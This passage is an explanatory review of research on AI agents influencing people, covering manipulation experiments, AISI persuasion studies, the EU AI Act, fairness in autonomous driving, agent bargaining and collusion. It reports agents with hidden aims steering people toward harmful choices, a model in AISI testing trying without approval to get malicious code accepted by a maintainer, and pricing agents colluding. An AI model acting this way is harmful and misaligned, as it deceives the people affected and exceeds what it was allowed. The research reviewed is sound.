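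A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. The table shows the results for emotional decisions, and what people said about the agents in both kinds of task.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
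|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

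In financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

Sabour and colleagues infer from the high helpfulness ratings that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, but someone can find an agent helpful while suspecting that it wants to sell them something. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, so more people may have suspected them than mentioned them. The tactics did not significantly increase harmful choices, but in financial tasks more people noticed something wrong when the agent used them. Because the decisions were hypothetical, participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

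### Persuading people with facts

In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reviews two years of its work, which includes dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. AISI found that AI systems can be better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

The review also describes an incident in AISI's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without the testers' approval, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Influencing the maintainer was only a means of completing the challenge.

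Much of AISI's evidence comes from experiments in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Telling models to emphasize facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This may be because a model that keeps adding facts runs out of reliable ones, so AISI does not conclude that false claims persuade better.

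These results complicate the idea that persuasion is acceptable because people can inspect the reasons. Although the reasons are open to inspection in principle, someone in a short conversation can't check dozens of factual claims.

### Changed compared with what?

Almost any AI system that people use will influence them, and often that is its purpose. Some researchers propose counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that orders math exercises to help students learn. Such a program would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommendation program to get them to study more math.

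An agent may also be unable to avoid influencing people, even by doing nothing. Many more people register as organ donors when the form signs them up unless they opt out, and every form needs some default for people who leave the box blank. Similarly, drivers learn that they can cut in front of a self-driving car that always waits.

If some influence is unavoidable, we need a baseline to judge whether it is harmful. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite compares the outcome with what would have happened without the action, but there are usually several possible baselines. In an invented example, someone in the ten-round trust game gains 5 units in each of the first seven rounds and loses 10 in each of the last three.

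| Compared with | Effect on the investor |
|---|---|
| Never investing | 5 units better off |
| Stopping after round seven | 30 units worse off |
| The agent repaying generously throughout | 45 units worse off |

An operator could truthfully say that this investor came out ahead. The last comparison assumes that the investor was entitled to continued generosity, which the agent never promised.

Sabour and colleagues found that the agent with only a hidden aim moved people to harmful emotional choices 29.5 percentage points more often than the neutral agent did. But the neutral agent also led many people to the best option, so part of the difference reflects good advice that people with the hidden-aim agent did not get. A comparison with people who had no adviser might give a different figure.

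The simplest baseline for judging a recommendation program's influence is what the user believed and wanted beforehand. This treats every change as suspect, even when someone learns something from the news. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how users would have changed without the program. However, "without the program" could mean showing posts at random, showing the newest first, using a competitor's program or having no platform at all. People might also have become more politically extreme without the program, and it is not obvious that a program should preserve that change.

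Whether influence counts as manipulation can also depend on how long a false impression lasts. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products have a misleading surface appeal, which the paper calls glossiness. In the model, AI benefits consumers when this appeal is short-lived but harms them when it lasts. Offering more products can make consumers worse off, because the platform can show them more low-quality glossy products.

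### When the agent changes what people want

Judging harm by a person's preferences becomes harder if the agent changes those preferences. Suppose someone values an hour of reading at 3 and an hour of short videos at 1. After a year of the agent's recommendations, they value reading at 1 and videos at 4, and spend their evenings on videos. Each hour they spend on videos instead of reading leaves them 2 worse off by their old preferences and 3 better off by their new ones.

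Judging influence by a person's old preferences would count every newly acquired taste as a loss, but judging it by their new ones would let an agent justify almost anything by making people like it. Optimizing over a long period creates an incentive to change what users want, because doing so now can make later rewards easier to earn.

What people seek can also differ from what they enjoy. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported long-term AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A company that measured only use would count this as a success and miss the drop in enjoyment. People became most attached to models whose behavior was moderately relationship-seeking.

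Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what preferences and habits they would like to have, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. Researchers could also ask afterward whether users approve of how they have changed. Asking in advance avoids the risk that the change itself produced the approval, but people can't always foresee what they will come to value. Platforms may also have little interest in respecting users' wishes to spend less time there.

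Designers may be able to remove a program's reason to change a user's preferences. They can have it choose actions as if these had no effect on certain parts of the user's state, such as moods or beliefs. The program would then have no reason to target those parts, although it might still change them by accident.

This difficulty is less serious for the car, because yielding to the car doesn't change what the driver wants. We can therefore judge the result by the driver's own preferences, although we still have to choose a baseline.

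### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Among other things, it prohibits selling or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
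- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule isn't limited to language, so it could cover influence through action alone. An ordinary merge would almost certainly fall outside it. The driver makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, but they can see the car and understand what it is doing, and losing a second is not significant harm. A car that bluffed would be closer to meeting the conditions, particularly if the bluff were likely to cause crashes.

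An agent that gained people's trust in order to take their savings would be much more likely to break the law. It could be deceptive without making false statements, and the Act's preamble lists financial losses as a possible form of significant harm. The adviser in the Anthropic trial concealed its assigned side, but significant harm would be difficult to prove because both options were defensible. A similar adviser that secretly favored its owner's bad investments would be more likely to break the rule.

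The word "purposefully" raises the question of intent again, because a system may learn a manipulative technique that no engineer wanted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which analyzed a draft of the law, proposes looking at the system's incentives, intent and covertness, where intent would separate systematic manipulation from an accident. On this reading, a system could use a technique purposefully even if its designers never chose it. The final Act doesn't define "purposefully", but under its preamble the provider or operator need not have intended significant harm.

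It is also uncertain how the law would treat small losses spread over many people. A fleet that delayed each of a million drivers by five seconds a day would waste almost 1,400 hours daily without seriously harming any one of them. Under the preamble, harm can accumulate over time, but the text is unclear on whether to add up minor losses across a population.

Article 5 separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive, but the rule doesn't cover every trait an agent could exploit. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to harmful financial choices, and low self-esteem alone is not on the list. Cautious driving isn't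 listed either, so a car that sought out drivers who tend to brake wouldn't meet this condition unless it was in effect singling them out by age or another listed characteristic.

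## How can unfair outcomes be measured and prevented?

When a fleet of self-driving cars delays many drivers by a few seconds each, its owner gains and the drivers lose time, though the fleet may not manipulate anyone or break any law. Whether this is unfair depends on what we measure. We could check whether both sides get equal payoffs, anyone is worse off than they would be without the fleet, the two sides share the burden equally, or each side has an equal chance of going first.

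An invented case shows how these measures can give different results. A person driving to work and an empty robotaxi meet twice, at a merge and then at a crossing. Waiting takes 3 seconds at the merge and 9 at the crossing. Each second lost counts as 3 points for the commuter but only 1 for the taxi. If a person had been driving the other car, the commuter would have lost 2 seconds in total and the other car 14.

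| What happens | Driver's delay | Taxi's delay | Cost to driver | Cost to taxi | Driver goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi waits both times | 0 s | 12 s | 0 | 12 | Twice |
| Driver waits at the merge, taxi at the crossing | 3 s | 9 s | 9 | 9 | Once |
| Taxi goes first both times but slows to leave a wide gap | 4 s | 4 s | 12 | 4 | Never |

Taking turns gives equal payoffs and equal chances of going first. Equal delays require the taxi to go first both times. Having the taxi always wait is the only arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than with a human in the other car. Equal chances can also be misleading. If the driver waited at the crossing instead of the merge, each side would still go first once, but the driver would lose 9 seconds and the taxi 3.

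The average delay is lowest when the taxi goes first both times. It is then 4 seconds, compared with 8 when people drive both cars. The taxi's operator could truthfully claim to have halved the average delay, even though the driver's delay had doubled from 2 seconds to 4. Requiring that nobody be worse off would rule this out, but the operator could still keep all the gains.

Bargaining raises a similar problem, because someone can take part in every deal and still get bad terms. Godazgar and colleagues estimated that players labeled AI got £0.117 less than players labeled Human even in deals that all three players accepted. Checking who takes part would miss this gap, but it would work better for the gender gap that Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found in the same game, where women earned less mostly because others left them out of deals.

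A formula may also fail to match what people consider fair. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot divided cookie-decorating tasks between two workers. The researchers' original measure compared how well the tasks suited each worker's skills and preferences. It let one worker's advantage in skill cancel out the other's advantage in preference, and it did not reliably match participants' sense of fairness. A new measure based on equity seemed to work better. The two user studies are a reason to check formulas with the people affected, but with only six and seven participants, they are not good evidence for any particular formula.

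### The courtesy cost

A designer can build concern for other drivers into a car's objective. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a planner that minimizes

$$C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, $C_H$ is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in a baseline situation. The second term is the courtesy cost, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose merging ahead saves the car 6 seconds and delays the driver by 4 seconds compared with the baseline. The car merges at $\lambda = 1$, because it saves more time than the driver loses, but waits at $\lambda = 2$, because the driver's delay is then weighted as 8 seconds.

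The car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this by people's loss aversion. They considered three baselines:

- The autonomous car is not on the road.
- The car does whatever helps the driver most.
- The car carries on as it was.

In many situations the choice of baseline makes no difference, but in one simulation it reversed the result. A driver wanted to turn right onto a road where the autonomous car was approaching from the left. One baseline was the car carrying on, which would have made the driver slow down. Compared with that, going first did not inconvenience the driver any further, so the "courteous" car went first. Under the other two baselines, it braked and let the driver turn.

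In simulated lane changes, a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the driver behind it brake. As $\lambda$ rose, the car left more room, until the driver could keep a steady speed. When the driver started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind the driver instead.

Courtesy to one person can disadvantage someone else. In another simulation, a car with a high $\lambda$ backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver could get past. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to set $\lambda$ and to be courteous to everyone at once.

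One option is to copy human drivers. Sun and colleagues fitted their objective to 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway and tested it on 53 others. The planned paths were closer to the drivers' actual paths when the objective included a term for courtesy. This suggests that people drive with some courtesy, but nobody in the study drove near a car programmed to be courteous.

Human courtesy also varies from place to place. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defined courtesy as leaving the other driver's plans unchanged and studied 219 encounters at three roundabouts. Among drivers about to enter, courtesy was the main motive 49% of the time at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs. The German figure comes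 from 26 encounters at one roundabout, so it is weak evidence about Germany as a whole. Still, a car that learned courtesy from local drivers would learn to be less courteous in places where drivers show little courtesy.

### Planning for both drivers

Another approach is to have the car plan for both drivers' rewards. In Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, the car maximizes

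$$R_J = \alpha R_{\text{car}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{person}}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ makes the car completely selfish. Unlike the courtesy cost, this gives the car credit for helping. Suppose that slowing down would cost the car 1 second and save the driver 3. A car that applies the courtesy cost against the baseline of carrying on has no reason to slow down, but a car that weights both rewards equally does. The two methods also predict people differently. Sun and colleagues' planner assumes that the driver responds selfishly, while the planner that Bansal and colleagues built assumes that the driver also tries to maximize the joint reward.

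Bansal and colleagues tested their planner with 21 people, who drove a simulated car with a keyboard. The person and the autonomous car started side by side and had to swap lanes before the road ended. The table shows how often each failed under three of the six settings.

| Weight on the car's own reward | Person failed to change lanes | Car failed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
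| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People also changed lanes significantly faster with the balanced car than with the selfish one. The car that counted only the person's reward did worst, and people rated it the least considerate. It got no reward for reaching its own lane, so it steered almost at random even after the person had finished. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise reports that neither complete selfishness nor complete altruism gives the best result for traffic.

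The balanced car's advantage may not come entirely from fairness. The selfish car's model predicted that people would actively help it reach its lane, but they often didn't, so its plans were also based on worse predictions.

### When people take advantage of courtesy

The courtesy cost measures the inconvenience the car causes other drivers but not the inconvenience they cause its passengers. If drivers learn that a car will always make room, its passengers may bear most of the delay.

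Recordings from real roads show that drivers treat autonomous cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 meters ahead of a human. The difference was almost as large when the researchers compared only cases at similar speeds.

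Drivers may be exploiting the Waymos, or they may have correctly learned that a Waymo brakes smoothly and needs less room. Some details support the second explanation. Gaps were under 5 meters 9.1% of the time ahead of Waymos, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers. Cars cutting in were also going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo behind them, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when the car behind had a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret this as a sign of exploitation, but a car that is pulling away can safely use a shorter gap. The Waymos slowed only slightly, typically by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

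A car could instead defend its right of way. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a system that learns how each nearby driver behaves, predicts how they would react to each maneuver, and plans as a Stackelberg leader to prevent cut-ins. It succeeded in simulations, but it doesn't account for the randomness in how people drive. Defending the right of way may also be fairer to the drivers behind, who get held up when a car is too passive.

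### People with unequal agents

Outcomes can also be unfair when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100 and told the company's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting them.

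Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the version with real deals, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two others, where the deals were only simulated, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across all four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were sizable. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

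People rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides. This is probably because a price can look reasonable on its own. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that a better agent would have got $65. Anthropic did not design the experiment to explain why people failed to notice the difference.

Some participants may have noticed a difference between the models' results. In the survey, participants ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This could easily be chance (p = 0.345), but 28 people are too few to rule out that a majority noticed a difference.

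Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve its results, so people with the weaker model probably couldn't have compensated with better instructions. They may still have gained from trading, so checking only whether they were worse off than without agents could miss the unfairness.

### Bargaining styles and delegation

Two other experiments used a trading game for three players. Each starts with colored chips that are worth different amounts to different players, and they take turns proposing trades. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play the game, then repeated the same games with language models and with statistical agents. The statistical agents estimated what the chips were worth to the other players from the trades those players accepted or refused.

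The researchers compared each group's total gain with the highest total possible without leaving any player worse off than they started. In the three-color version, people reached 59% of this maximum and language models up to 62%. The statistical agents reached 74% to 80% across versions.

People and the language model GPT-4o earned similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one-for-one trades of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and the statistical agents asked for more than they offered. Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so the results don't show who would gain in a mixed group. A generous agent can do well among other generous agents but might lose heavily to one that demands more. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend examining how agents bargain as well as what they earn.

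In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the game with optional help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group of three played once with an advisor that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and once with a delegate that acted for the player. Participants preferred the advisor, which 44% would choose again, compared with 19% for the delegate.

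Only the delegate seemed to raise groups' earnings. Groups using it earned 8.4 percentage points more of the possible maximum than all-human groups from an earlier experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10). People changed 29% of the offers the advisor suggested, lowering them more often than raising them.

The delegates did not appear to exploit people who bargained for themselves. In these games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer earned 21.8% of the group maximum on average, slightly more than the 20.1% earned by those who did. People in the all-human groups averaged 17.9%. But players chose whether to use the delegate, so better bargainers may have preferred to make their own offers. Everyone had access to the same model and nobody could see who was using it, so the experiment did not test the effects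 of unequal agents or the penalty that people face when others see them as AI.

### Disclosure, testing and better objectives

Experiments with people have tested disclosure, some changes to agents' objectives, and the effect of agents on mixed groups of humans and machines. The evidence for mixing different models and for anti-collusion measures comes mainly from programs interacting with one another.

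Disclosure lets people know they are dealing with an AI agent, but it can reduce cooperation, which may hurt whoever the agent represents. It would not have solved the problem in Project Deal, where everyone knew that AI agents were bargaining. Participants did not know which model they had or what similar items sold for. Anthropic did not test whether this information would have helped.

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations and reporting who is worse off, because a group average can hide unequal outcomes. In their two-road game, for example, the agents' trips took 80 minutes and the people's took 44. Such tests can reveal a problem before it affects many people, though they don't fix it. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest testing agents in simulation, then in small real-world trials, and allowing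 full use only if they pass both.

Changing agents' objectives addresses the cause of unfair outcomes more directly. Bansal and colleagues' balanced planner did well with people, and so did the fair agents that played the prisoner's dilemma, although both tests were in simple games. The courtesy cost and the fleets whose objectives include the delay they cause have been tested only in simulations and on recorded traffic. These objectives are also hard to enforce, because an owner who is worse off when the agent is courteous has a reason to make it less so.

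Mixing different models can keep agents from all making the same choice. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. But Project Deal shows that when some agents are stronger than others, the people with weaker ones can lose out. It would therefore be better to mix models that choose differently but are about equally capable.

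### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Idowu and colleagues also propose adapting the methods that authorities use against human cartels, such as punishing collusion. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, pricing programs lost reward when they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A real regulator would need a better benchmark, since the average is too high when all sellers collude.

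Another method is to reward the first colluder to defect. When European authorities punished a cartel of truck makers in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. For pricing programs, Banerjee has proposed that an authority guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. If the guarantee covered the losses from retaliation, the cut would be profitable, so in theory every seller would rush to cut first and the authority would never have to pay. But agents might learn to alternate between colluding and cutting prices to collect the money.

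Authorities can also make collusion harder to sustain, for example by using sealed bids or delaying information about rivals' prices. This fits Calvano and colleagues' finding that programs with no memory of past prices charged close to the competitive level. But hiding prices from sellers may also hide them from buyers, who need to compare prices to notice they are overpaying.

Idowu and colleagues describe several problems that are worse with AI than with human cartels. Agents trained on similar data may charge similar prices without coordinating, so similar prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. A company can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy, so penalties have to apply to the company itself. It is also hard to write a rule that covers only harmful coordination. A ban on all coordination between agents would stop sellers from keeping prices high, but would also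 stop autonomous cars from taking turns at a crossing.
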